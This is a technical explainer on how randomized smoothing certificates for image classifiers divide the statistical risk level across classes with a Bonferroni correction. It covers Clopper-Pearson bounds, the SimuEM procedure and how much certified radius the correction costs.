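# The Bonferroni correction over classes in randomized smoothing certificates

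## How a smoothed classifier is certified from random votes

Randomized smoothing gives a classifier a mathematical guarantee against small adversarial changes to its input. The procedure adds random noise to many copies of the input, counts the classifier's prediction on each copy as a vote, and uses the vote counts to compute a distance from the input within which the winning class cannot change. Because the counts are random, the guarantee has a small permitted risk of being wrong. When the guarantee relies on bounds for several classes at once, a common practice is to divide that risk by the number of classes. This is a Bonferroni correction, and it shortens the guaranteed distance.

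An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen by an attacker, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer although a person would hardly notice the change. Many defences train a model to withstand known attacks, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts that stronger attacks later broke many of them. A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. Size is measured as Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could move a single pixel across its whole range of 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps each.

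Smoothing starts from a base classifier, which can be any model that assigns an input to one class. Given an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier picks most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) is added to each pixel of x. The top class A has the highest vote probability, p_A, and the runner-up B has the second highest, p_B. The certified radius R is a distance from x within which the smoothed classifier's prediction provably stays the same. This guarantee does not extend to the base classifier, which may remain as fragile as before.

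The mathematics does not depend on how the base classifier works inside, so the method scales to large neural networks. The base classifier must still recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train it on them. More noise permits larger radii but destroys detail. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed classifier was right on 67% of test images at σ = 0.25 and on 44% at σ = 1.

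### Two formulas for the radius

If the two probabilities are known, Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed prediction cannot change within

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

A certificate of this form is a top-two certificate. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability p into the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The function grows without limit as p approaches 1, but slowly, reaching only 3.09 at p = 0.999.

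The proof bounds how much a shift of the input can change the class probabilities. Moving x by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. Among all base classifiers that give class A a probability of p_A at the original input, the worst case splits the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability. By the same argument, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The radius is the distance at which these two probabilities are equal. It is the best possible radius because, for any longer shift, the smoothed prediction changes for some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B.

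The second formula needs only p_A. All the rivals together share a probability of 1 − p_A, so no single rival can have more than that. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B gives the one-versus-rest certificate,

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

which treats every rival as part of one merged class.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the top-two radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28), or about 0.53. The one-versus-rest radius is 0.5 × 0.84, or about 0.42. At a distance of 0.42, class A's probability could fall to one half in the worst case, so the one-versus-rest certificate stops there. The top-two certificate extends to 0.53, where A and B would tie at about 41% each in the worst case, because it also uses B's starting probability of 0.1.

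With just two classes the formulas agree, since p_B then equals 1 − p_A. For example, *Double Down on Defense* (2026) smooths the decision whether two images match according to their perceptual hashes (compact fingerprints), so the only possible votes are "match" and "no match". With three or more classes, the top-two radius is at least as large as the one-versus-rest radius, as Delattre, Caillon and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

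### From a vote count to a bound

In practice, p_A and p_B are unknown, because no formula gives the share of all possible noisy copies that a neural network assigns to each class. Instead, one draws noise at random, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and counts the votes. The radius formulas remain valid if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B, so the task is to find bounds from these votes that are very likely to hold.

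The risk level α, usually 0.001, is the permitted probability that the certificate for an input is wrong. This probability is over the random noise in the procedure, so if someone certified the same input repeatedly with fresh noise, at most one run in a thousand would return a radius that is too large. The guarantee describes the procedure before it is run. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, stresses that such confidence intervals guarantee nothing about an individual estimate after it has been computed.

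Since α applies to each input separately, a test set of 500 images may contain one or two false certificates, but the effect on published results is small. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5. With their correction for possibly false certificates, the figure is at least 48%, with 99.9% confidence.

The Clopper-Pearson method is the standard way to compute the bounds. Suppose a class receives k of n independent votes. Its vote count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. For each candidate vote probability p, one can therefore compute the probability that the class would receive k or more votes. If p is very small, a count that high is unlikely. The method rules out every p for which this probability is α or less, and the lower bound is where the remaining values begin.

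A known identity between the binomial and Beta distributions makes the bound easy to compute, as Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains. Write B(q; a, b) for the q-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, meaning the value that has a share q of that distribution below it. In the form that Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, use for smoothing, the bounds are

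lower bound = B(α; k, n − k + 1)

upper bound = B(1 − α; k + 1, n − k).

Each of these bounds, taken alone, fails with probability at most α. In two extreme cases, they can be computed without the Beta distribution. If all n votes go to the class, the lower bound is α^(1/n). If none do, the upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n), which is small but still positive.

Voráček gives an example with two votes and α = 0.05. If both votes go to the class, the lower bound on its probability is the value of p for which p² = 0.05, about 0.224. If one does, the bound is about 0.025, and if neither does, it is 0. If the true probability is 0.1, the bound is false only when both votes go to the class, which happens 1% of the time, below the permitted 5%. If the true probability is above 0.224, the bound is never false. The method keeps the chance of a false bound at or below α for every true probability, and for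 most of them the chance is lower than α.

With realistic numbers, the bound is much closer to the observed share. If 80,000 of 100,000 votes go to the top class and α = 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.796. At σ = 0.5, the one-versus-rest radius is then 0.414, compared with 0.421 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.8. With 800 of 1,000 votes, the bound drops to about 0.758 and the radius to 0.35.

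Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the one-versus-rest radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Consistent with this limit, Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1 when they used this noise level on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes.

### A pilot sample and an estimation sample

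The Clopper-Pearson bound applies to a class that someone has named before counting. Since the top class is unknown too, Cohen and colleagues split the work into two stages:

1. Draw a small pilot sample of votes, 100 by default, and note which class gets the most. Then discard these votes.
2. Draw a new and much larger estimation sample, 100,000 votes by default, and count the votes for the class from the first stage.
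3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on that class's probability at risk level α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class together with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no certificate.

The estimation sample must be fresh because using the same votes to choose the top class and estimate its probability favours classes that received extra votes by chance. In the earlier example with two votes and α = 0.05, suppose that ten classes each have a true probability of 0.1. For a class named in advance, the false bound of 0.224 occurs 1% of the time. If the class is named after the vote, the false bound occurs whenever the two votes agree, whichever class they agree on. This happens 10% of the time, which is twice the permitted risk. The risk can also rise with large samples when two classes are almost tied near one half. Either could by chance get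 enough votes to produce a false bound, so picking the winner after the count would bring the risk close to 2α.

A wrong guess in the pilot stage does little harm. Suppose the pilot sample favours a class whose true probability is 0.3. That class will get about 30,000 of the 100,000 votes in the estimation sample, so its lower bound will be far below one half and the procedure will abstain. A class that is not the true top class cannot have a probability above one half, so it can receive a certificate only if its lower bound exceeds its true probability, and α already covers that event. The pilot stage therefore needs no share of the risk. A wrong guess usually just loses the certificate, which counts against the classifier in certified accuracy, the share of test inputs classified correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

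This is still the usual procedure. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes typical implementations as using a small pilot budget, followed by 10,000 to 100,000 votes for a one-sided bound on p_A. At 100,000 votes per image, certifying the 50,000 images of an ImageNet evaluation takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026), which instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares. Making up for a loose bound by drawing more votes therefore takes a lot of computing time.

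The two-stage procedure needs only one bound because it uses the one-versus-rest formula. The larger top-two radius requires a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B that hold at the same time. The class counts all come from the same votes, so more votes for one class mean fewer for the others. Delattre and colleagues warn that bounds on such interdependent quantities need extra care.

The votes do not reliably identify the runner-up, which is the rival class with the highest true probability. If two rivals have probabilities of 6.0% and 5.9%, a sample of 100,000 votes will put them in the wrong order about 18% of the time. An upper bound on p_B has to hold for the true runner-up, which on ImageNet could be any of 999 classes. Jia and colleagues therefore bound every class at once, each at a risk level of α divided by the number of classes.

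## Why the risk level is divided by the number of classes

Suppose a base classifier with c possible classes votes on n noisy copies of one image. The c vote counts add up to n and form a multinomial sample, in which each vote falls into one of the c classes with unknown probabilities p_1, ..., p_c that sum to 1. The count for any one class is binomial, so the Clopper-Pearson method can bound that class's probability.

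The votes do not reliably identify the runner-up, so the certificate puts an upper bound on the probability of every rival class. If all these bounds hold, the true runner-up's probability is at most its own bound, and therefore at most the largest bound. The certificate can use that largest bound without identifying the runner-up.

The same idea appears in general form in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), which concerns estimates for an option chosen because it looked best. If a set of intervals simultaneously covers all the unknown quantities with probability at least 1 − α, then any bound derived from them also holds with at least that probability, even if one decides which bound to derive after seeing the data. In smoothing, one sees the data before choosing which rival class to treat as B.

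### The union bound

It remains to make all c bounds hold together. Let E_i be the event that the bound for class i is false. Then

P(at least one bound is false) ≤ P(E_1) + ... + P(E_c)

≤ c × (α/c) = α, if each bound fails with probability at most α/c.

The first line is the union bound, which holds because the sum on the right counts an outcome once for every bound that fails, while the left side counts it only once. The second line gives the Bonferroni correction. At α = 0.001, each bound may fail with probability 0.0001 if there are ten classes and 0.000001 if there are 1,000. Any other split that adds up to α would also satisfy the proof, but an equal split is the convention.

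No step of the proof multiplies probabilities, so the errors need not be independent, which matters because the class counts depend on one another. Delattre and colleagues rely on a textbook theorem by Hochberg and Tamhane (1987) that the correction controls the overall risk even for dependent tests.

In the earlier example with two votes, ten equally likely classes and α = 0.05, the false bound of 0.224 arose 10% of the time. This equals the sum of the ten 1% risks, because two votes cannot agree on two classes at once. The correction gives each class a risk level of 0.005, so two agreeing votes give a lower bound of √0.005, or about 0.07. This bound is correct, since the true probability is 0.1.

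Even if the errors were independent, the correction could be only very slightly milder than dividing by the number of classes. If 1,000 bounds each failed independently with probability one in a million, the chance of at least one failure would be 0.0009995, compared with the union bound of 0.001. The union bound is more conservative than necessary when failures tend to coincide, or when some of them could not harm the certificate.

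### SimuEM step by step

Jia and colleagues call their version of this procedure SimuEM. They built it for top-k predictions, where the smoothed classifier returns the k classes with the highest vote probabilities, as a search engine returns several results. The certificate guarantees that a given label l stays among those k. For k = 1 this is the ordinary certificate, and the procedure runs as follows:

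1. Fix the label l. In their experiments it is the true label of the test image, so they need no pilot sample to choose it.
2. Draw n noisy copies, 100,000 by default, and count the votes n_i for every class i.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_l as B(α/c; n_l, n − n_l + 1).
4. For every other class i, compute an upper bound on p_i as B(1 − α/c; n_i + 1, n − n_i).
5. Take the largest of these upper bounds, or 1 minus the lower bound on p_l if that is smaller.
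6. Put the two bounds into the top-two formula. Return the radius if it is positive, and abstain otherwise.

The Beta quantiles are the same as in the single-class case, with α/c in place of α. Suppose c = 10, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and class l gets 80,000 of 100,000 votes and the runner-up gets 10,000. The lower bound is then about 0.795 and the largest upper bound about 0.104, which gives a radius of about 0.52. The one-versus-rest certificate, which uses all of α for a single bound, gives a radius of 0.414 for the same votes.

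With probability at least 1 − α, all c inequalities hold, in which case the radius theorem applies. The returned radius is therefore too large with probability at most α.

For larger k, more of the upper bounds enter the calculation. A label drops out of the top three only if three rivals overtake it, and then any t of those three must together have at least t times its probability. The certified radius is the distance R at which

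Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ) = min over t ≤ k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_t) + R/σ)/t.

Here p_l is the lower bound on the probability of class l. The term s_t is the sum of the t smallest of the k largest upper bounds among the other classes, capped at 1 − p_l. R has no closed formula for k above 1, so Jia and colleagues find it by binary search, to within 0.00001.

For k = 1, only two of the c bounds affect the radius. All the upper bounds have the same risk level, so the largest always belongs to the rival with the most votes, and a program could skip the others. The risk calculation still covers them, because another rival might have received the most votes with different noise. Some work nevertheless assigns α/2 to each of the two bounds that affect the radius, which Delattre and colleagues call incorrect.

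The risk level is divided by the number of bounds, which equals the number of classes, c, only because l is fixed in advance. SimuEM then needs one lower bound and c − 1 upper bounds. If the same votes also decided which class to certify, the plain union bound would have to cover a lower and an upper bound for every class, or 2c bounds. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts bounds on both sides. It smooths models that predict several distinct outcomes, such as a car turning at once or waiting, and sorts the predictions into M clusters. Each cluster needs a lower and an upper bound on its probability, plus a lower bound on the probability of a smaller region inside it, so each of the 3M bounds gets 1/(3M) of the permitted risk.

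### Goodman's intervals and those of Sison and Glaz

Statistics already had methods for bounding all the probabilities of a multinomial sample together. Jia and colleagues considered two of them and rejected both.

Goodman's intervals, from 1965, rest on the chi-squared test, which approximates the distribution of the counts by a smooth curve. The approximation requires an expected count of at least 5 in every class, which means a probability of at least 0.00005 when there are 100,000 votes. Jia and colleagues found that ImageNet usually violates this condition, because some of its 1,000 classes have probabilities close to zero and get at most five votes even from a very large sample. Clopper-Pearson bounds require no minimum count, so an ImageNet class with no votes among 100,000 still gets a valid upper bound, about 0.00014 at a risk level of one in a million. Goodman's intervals also split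 α evenly over the classes, so using them would not have avoided the division.

The intervals of Sison and Glaz (1995) have a joint confidence level of approximately 1 − α, so the actual level can be slightly lower. The proof of a certificate requires a level of at least 1 − α, so even a small shortfall leaves a gap in the proof. Jia and colleagues instead used Clopper-Pearson bounds with the union bound, which give wider intervals but guarantee a joint level of at least 1 − α for any number of votes and any class probabilities.

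### How the practice spread

Papers on randomized smoothing used the correction before any of them stated the divisor explicitly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) bound the two largest probabilities with one-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals "along with Bonferroni correction". For details, they refer to Lecuyer and colleagues, who gave the first certificate for randomized smoothing. Li, Wang and colleagues use 95% intervals and account for the remaining risk by multiplying the measured accuracy by 0.95.

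Cohen and colleagues found it "a little bit tricky, statistically speaking" to bound both probabilities while also identifying the top class, so they used the one-versus-rest certificate instead. They considered its bound on p_B reasonably tight because their base classifiers tended to put most of their votes on the top class. Jia and colleagues judged that bound too conservative for top-k predictions and stated the rule α/c, which divides the risk level α by the number of classes c.

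In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) use the same rule with non-Gaussian noise to certify classifiers of graphs, such as social networks, and of other binary data. Their noise deletes existing edges with one probability and adds new ones with another, and they solve a small optimisation problem instead of using the formula that contains Φ⁻¹. The votes are still counts over C classes, so they still compute a Clopper-Pearson bound for each class at α/C, an approach they credit to Jia and colleagues.

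Bojchevski and colleagues also point out that, when the probabilities are estimated, bounding the rival classes separately can give a worse certificate than merging them, because the correction lowers the bound on the top class as well. This cannot happen with exact probabilities. In most of their experiments, the separate bounds still gave the better certificate.

Recent papers also divide α by the number of classes, though not always consistently. Delattre and colleagues set the level for each class at α/c, choose the class with the highest lower bound as the top class, and use the highest upper bound among the others for the runner-up. In Liang's *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the pseudocode bounds each of m classes at α/m, but the formulas that follow it use α/2 for the top two. In *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve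 Certified Robustness* (2023), the listed steps of the pseudocode pass α undivided to the interval routine for each of the two largest vote shares.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) still cite Goodman in *Position* as the source of the lower and upper bounds in the top-two radius. They argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security, and they include the formula as background. They do not write out Goodman's intervals, check the expected counts or run an experiment with the intervals, so the citation is not evidence against the objection that Jia and colleagues raised.

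### Divisions of α that have nothing to do with classes

The union bound applies whenever several statements must hold together, so a smoothing paper may divide α for reasons other than the number of classes. In image segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, so a guarantee for all pixels at once has to divide α among them. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels involves a million statements, whether the model distinguishes two classes or 200.

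Test inputs usually require no division, because α applies to each one separately. The correction for possibly false certificates in a whole test set comes from a lemma by Cohen and colleagues, which Jia and colleagues reuse. If a share a of m test inputs receives a certificate at some radius, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true share is at least

(a − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

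The number of classes does not appear. For a test set of 500 images, dividing α by 500 would be far stricter than necessary. It would guard against even one false certificate in the whole set, but a few are acceptable in an accuracy figure.

Sampling in stages is another reason to divide. Someone who checks the votes after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 copies, and stops as soon as the result looks good enough, has three chances to be misled. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) applies Bonferroni's inequality over the stages. If each of κ intervals fails with probability at most δ, all of them hold with probability at least 1 − κδ. Standard smoothing does not need this correction because, as Voráček notes, it fixes the number of votes beforehand.

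A certificate may also combine two guarantees. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level depend on the input. It guarantees, with risk β, that the noise level stays constant within some distance of the input. It separately guarantees, with risk α, that the predicted class at that noise level stays the same within a second distance. Both guarantees hold within the smaller of the two distances with probability at least 1 − α − β.

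When several of these reasons apply, the divisors can multiply. For example, a procedure that bounds ten classes at each of three stages computes 30 bounds, so splitting α equally gives each one α/30.

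## How much certified radius the correction costs

Dividing the risk level α by the number of classes c changes the confidence bounds much less than it changes α, even when c is 1,000, because the bounds depend on the logarithm of α.

### How interval width grows with the number of classes

Take a class whose vote probability p is well away from 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its share of n votes can stray from p. The share exceeds p by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). To make this probability equal to α/c, set

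t = √(log(c/α)/(2n)),

where log is the natural logarithm. A bound placed at this distance from the observed share fails with probability at most α/c. Since log(c/α) = log(c) + log(1/α), ten times as many classes add only 2.3 to the logarithm. At α = 0.001 it is 6.9 without the correction, 9.2 for ten classes and 13.8 for 1,000.

Hoeffding's inequality ignores the fact that vote shares fluctuate less when p is far from one half. The normal approximation takes this into account and gives a width of about

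z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where z is the point on the standard bell curve with an area of α/c to its right. At α = 0.001, z is 3.09 without the correction, 3.72 for ten classes, 4.75 for 1,000 and 5.61 for a hypothetical 100,000. If 80% of 10,000 votes go to the top class, the lower bound is about 1.2 percentage points below the observed share without the correction and 1.9 points below it with 1,000 classes.

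When a class's probability is close to 0 or 1, the width of its confidence interval follows a different rule. A class that gets none of the n votes has the upper bound 1 − (α/c)^(1/n), which is approximately log(c/α)/n. Without the correction and with α = 0.05, this is the "rule of three" from medical statistics, by which a side effect that has not occurred in n patients has a probability of at most about 3/n. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, gives the corrected version for many possible outcomes, with the number of outcomes inside the logarithm. According to Voráček, the square-root rule applies when np(1 − p) is large, and the width shrinks to the order of log(1/α)/n when np(1 − p) is around 1.

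In the first case, correcting for 1,000 classes makes the interval about 1.5 times as wide (4.75/3.09). In the second, it makes the interval twice as wide (13.8/6.9), but the uncorrected interval is much narrower than in the first case.

### From width to radius

The radius formulas apply Φ⁻¹ to the bounds, so the effect of a wider interval depends on the slope of this function. At p the slope is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the bell curve. It is 2.5 at p = 0.5, 3.6 at 0.8, 38 at 0.99 and about 300 at 0.999. If the correction lowers the bound on p_A by a small amount a and raises the bound on p_B by a small amount b, the top-two radius shrinks by about

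(σ/2) × (a × slope at p_A + b × slope at p_B).

Suppose the top class gets 80% of 10,000 votes and the runner-up gets 10%. If each bound used the full α, the radius would be 1.01σ, but the two bounds would not be guaranteed to hold together with confidence 1 − α. Correcting for 1,000 classes reduces the radius to 0.99σ, a loss of 2.5%. With the same vote shares, the loss is 9% for 1,000 votes and 0.8% for 100,000 votes.

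For a whole test set, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, derive a rule of thumb. They consider the one-versus-rest radius and assume that p_A is at least 0.8 for all inputs. The average radius is then a share of about

1 − 1.64z/√n

of what unlimited votes would give. They use z at level α, but the formula works equally well for the lower bound at level α/c. With 10,000 votes, the share is 95% without the correction and 92% with 1,000 classes. With 1,000 votes it is 84% and 75%.

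The constant 1.64 is a reasonable average for p_A between 0.8 and 0.99, where the exact slope gives values from about 1.3 to 1.7. At p_A = 0.999 the constant would have to be about 3, so the rule understates the loss for inputs on which the base classifier is almost unanimous. Seferis and colleagues found that p_A clusters near 1 in the models they examined on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so such inputs are common.

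### When every vote goes to one class

The extreme case allows an exact calculation. If all n votes go to class A, the corrected lower bound on p_A is (α/c)^(1/n). Every rival has no votes and the upper bound 1 − (α/c)^(1/n). The two bounds add up to 1, so the top-two formula reduces to

R = σΦ⁻¹((α/c)^(1/n)).

The one-versus-rest certificate uses the same formula with α in place of α/c. In this case, the separate bounds on the rivals do not increase the radius, and the correction only reduces it. The table gives the radius in multiples of σ for this case and for the 80% and 10% split, both with α = 0.001.

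| Votes for A and B | Number of votes | No correction | 10 classes | 1,000 classes | 100,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1,000 | 2.46 | 2.36 | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| 100% and 0% | 10,000 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 2.90 |
| 100% and 0% | 100,000 | 3.81 | 3.74 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| 80% and 10% | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 80% and 10% | 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 80% and 10% | 100,000 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

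With unanimous votes, the correction for 1,000 classes removes about 10% of the radius at 1,000 votes, 6% at 10,000 and 5% at 100,000. The interval doubles in width each time, yet the radius changes little, because the tail of the bell curve is so thin that a small step inwards doubles the area beyond it. At a distance of z standard deviations from the centre, that step is roughly log(2)/z, or about 0.2 for z between 3 and 4. For other numbers of classes, the loss is approximately

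(σ/z) × log(log(c/α)/log(1/α)).

The number of classes now sits inside two logarithms. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 classes therefore costs only another 0.09σ at 10,000 votes.

The correction also lowers the largest radius that a procedure can return. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 votes and 1,000 classes, this limit falls from 0.95 to 0.91. The corrected top-two certificate would therefore certify no image at a radius of 0.93, however robust the classifier is.

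### The same cost counted in votes

One can make up for the correction by drawing more votes. In the unanimous case, the corrected bound with n votes equals the uncorrected bound with m votes if

n/m = log(c/α)/log(1/α) = 1 + log(c)/log(1/α).

For α = 0.001, this ratio is 1.33 for ten classes, 2 for 1,000 and 2.67 for 100,000. For example, a radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes without the correction and 436,000 with the correction for 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics processor to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 votes, so doubling that number would add nearly two minutes per image.

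The factor is exactly 2 because the number of classes, 1,000, equals 1/α. With a larger α, the correction raises the bound by a larger factor. Painsky uses a 2006 cancer report from New Zealand, which counted 58 new cases among Māori women under 30 and distinguished 75 types of cancer, 38 of which did not occur. At α = 0.05, the rule of three puts the share of an unobserved type at no more than about 5%. Correcting for 75 types raises this to about 13%, a factor of 2.4. At α = 0.001, the same correction would raise the bound by a factor of only 1.6.

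For middling probabilities, the width is proportional to z/√n, so the number of votes must grow in proportion to z² to keep the width fixed. The correction therefore multiplies the number of votes needed by 1.45 for ten classes, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.3 for 100,000. These factors are somewhat larger than in the unanimous case because z² is smaller than 2 log(c/α) by an amount that changes little with c, and subtracting similar amounts from two numbers increases their ratio.

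On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, Seferis and colleagues measured an average one-versus-rest radius of 0.501 with 10,000 votes and 0.430 with 1,000. Removing nine tenths of the votes therefore reduced the radius by 14%. The correction for 1,000 classes is equivalent to removing only between a half and three fifths of the votes.

### Risk reserved for classes that cannot fail

Part of this loss in certified radius is avoidable, because the correction reserves risk for bounds that can never be false. The upper bound on a class's probability is smallest when the class gets no votes, where it equals 1 − (α/c)^(1/n). If the true probability is no larger than this, the bound holds for any votes, but the correction still gives the class a full share α/c of the permitted risk.

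For 1,000 classes, 10,000 votes and α = 0.001, the threshold is 0.00138. Since the class probabilities sum to 1, at most 724 classes can exceed it, and the bounds for the other 276 or more cannot fail. Usually far fewer than 724 do. If the top class has a probability of 0.8, the other classes share 0.2, and at most 144 of them can exceed the threshold. If the top class has a probability of 0.99, at most seven of the others can.

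More votes lower the threshold. With 100,000 votes it is 0.000138, and all 1,000 classes could exceed it. If the top class has 0.99, at most 72 rivals can exceed the threshold.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that dividing α by only the number of classes without votes invalidates the guarantee, because the choice of bounds then depends on the data. Suppose that α is 0.001, that 1,000 classes each have a probability of 0.001, and that there are 10,000 votes. The chance that at least one class gets no votes is about 4.4%. If exactly one class gets none, α stays undivided and the upper bound is 0.00069, which is below the true probability. The bounds for unseen classes would fail about 44 times as often as permitted. Dividing α by 1,000 instead gives an unseen class an upper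 bound of 0.00138, which is correct.

The example also exposes a circularity. The threshold depends on the divisor, so classes that cannot fail at α/1,000 may be able to fail at a higher risk level. A smaller divisor is safe only if it covers all the bounds that can fail at the level it produces. For 10,000 votes and α = 0.001, the divisor 741 satisfies this condition:

1. At a risk level of α/741, the smallest possible upper bound is 0.001351.
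2. At most 740 rivals can have a probability above this value, because 741 of them would together have more than 1.
3. Only these 740 upper bounds and the lower bound on the top class can fail, each with probability at most α/741.
4. The probability that any bound fails is therefore at most α, however many classes there are.

With 1,000 classes, reducing the divisor from 1,000 to 741 raises the unanimous radius by less than 0.01σ. With 100,000 classes, using 741 as the divisor raises the radius from 2.90σ to 3.00σ, which would remain valid for a million classes or more. With 100,000 votes, the same argument gives a divisor of roughly 6,400 and a radius of 3.60σ. ImageNet has fewer than 6,400 classes, so this divisor would not increase its radius.

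Painsky reaches nearly the same limit with a different proof. He bounds the largest probability among the unseen classes by a sum of powers of those probabilities, then finds the distribution that maximizes the expected value of this sum. The resulting upper bound does not depend on the number of classes, and is 0.00135 for 10,000 votes and α = 0.001. It covers only classes without votes, so a smoothing certificate would still need bounds for the top class and for the rivals that received votes.

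Both arguments require that the probabilities add up to 1. Colombi and colleagues study data without this constraint, such as which mutations each patient has, where many mutations can be common at once. They prove that, in the worst case, a valid upper bound for the unseen categories must grow like log(K/α)/n, where K is the number of unseen categories. In smoothing, each noisy copy casts a single vote, so the class probabilities add up to 1 and rare classes cannot increase the loss of certified radius indefinitely.

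### Why assuming independence would not help

The union bound itself would waste almost nothing if the errors were independent. Šidák's correction, which assumes independence, sets the risk level of each bound to

1 − (1 − α)^(1/c).

For α = 0.001 and 1,000 classes, this is 0.0000010005 instead of 0.000001. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius would grow by about 0.00001σ.

Colombi and colleagues confirm the point for a worst case in which k categories have equal probabilities and independent counts. The exact upper bound is then approximately log(k/α)/n, the same as with the Bonferroni correction.

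Šidák's correction would also lack a proof here, because the classes share a fixed number of votes, which makes all the upper bounds slightly less likely to hold together than if the counts were independent. A meaningful saving requires bounding far fewer quantities, since the loss depends on the logarithm of their number. With 10,000 unanimous votes, halving the number of classes from 1,000 to 500 would recover only about 0.02σ of the 0.21σ lost, while computing five bounds instead of 1,000 would recover 0.14σ. Sharper binomial intervals can narrow each bound a little, but the loss would still depend on log(c).

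### When the loss matters

Delattre and colleagues, who use 10,000 votes in their own experiments, call the division by c a possible limitation when there are many classes and few samples. The calculations support this. With 100,000 votes and ten classes, the correction reduces the radius by 2% when the vote is unanimous and by 0.3% when it splits 80% and 10%. With 1,000 votes and 1,000 classes, it reduces the radius by about 10% in both cases. The small losses at the usual settings also fit the finding of Cohen and colleagues that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α.

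The correction can also remove much of the radius when the gap between the top two classes is small, even with a moderate number of votes. Suppose p_A is 0.45, p_B is 0.40, and the vote shares match these probabilities. If the probabilities were known exactly, the top-two radius would be 0.064σ. With 10,000 votes, it would be 0.025σ without the correction, 0.017σ with the correction for ten classes, and 0.004σ for 1,000. With 100,000 classes, the procedure would abstain.

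The loss of 0.021σ for 1,000 classes is no larger than in the 80% and 10% example, but here it is most of the radius. With 1,000 classes and 10,000 votes, observed shares around these probabilities must differ by about 4.7 percentage points to give any certificate, compared with 3.1 points if each bound used the full α. With 100,000 votes, these thresholds are 1.5 and 1.0 points.

The one-versus-rest certificate cannot certify the input in this example, because it always abstains when p_A is below one half. The correction can therefore remove the largest fraction of the certified radius on inputs that only a top-two certificate can certify.

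## Merging all rival classes into one

The one-versus-rest certificate merges all the rivals into one class, so it doesn't have to divide α. It needs a single Clopper-Pearson bound at the full risk level, whether there are ten classes or 100,000. Jia and colleagues call this method BinoCP.

### Why a single bound is enough

Let A be the class that the pilot sample picked, and let L be the lower bound on its probability p_A. With probability at least 1 − α, p_A is at least L, so the rival classes together have probability at most 1 − L. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is enough to certify a radius if L is above one half. In that case L is larger than 1 − L, so A must be the true top class, and the one-versus-rest formula gives a valid radius with L in place of p_A.

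The merged class has probability at most 1 − L exactly when class A has probability at least L. The two bounds therefore hold or fail together, so the upper bound needs no separate share of α.

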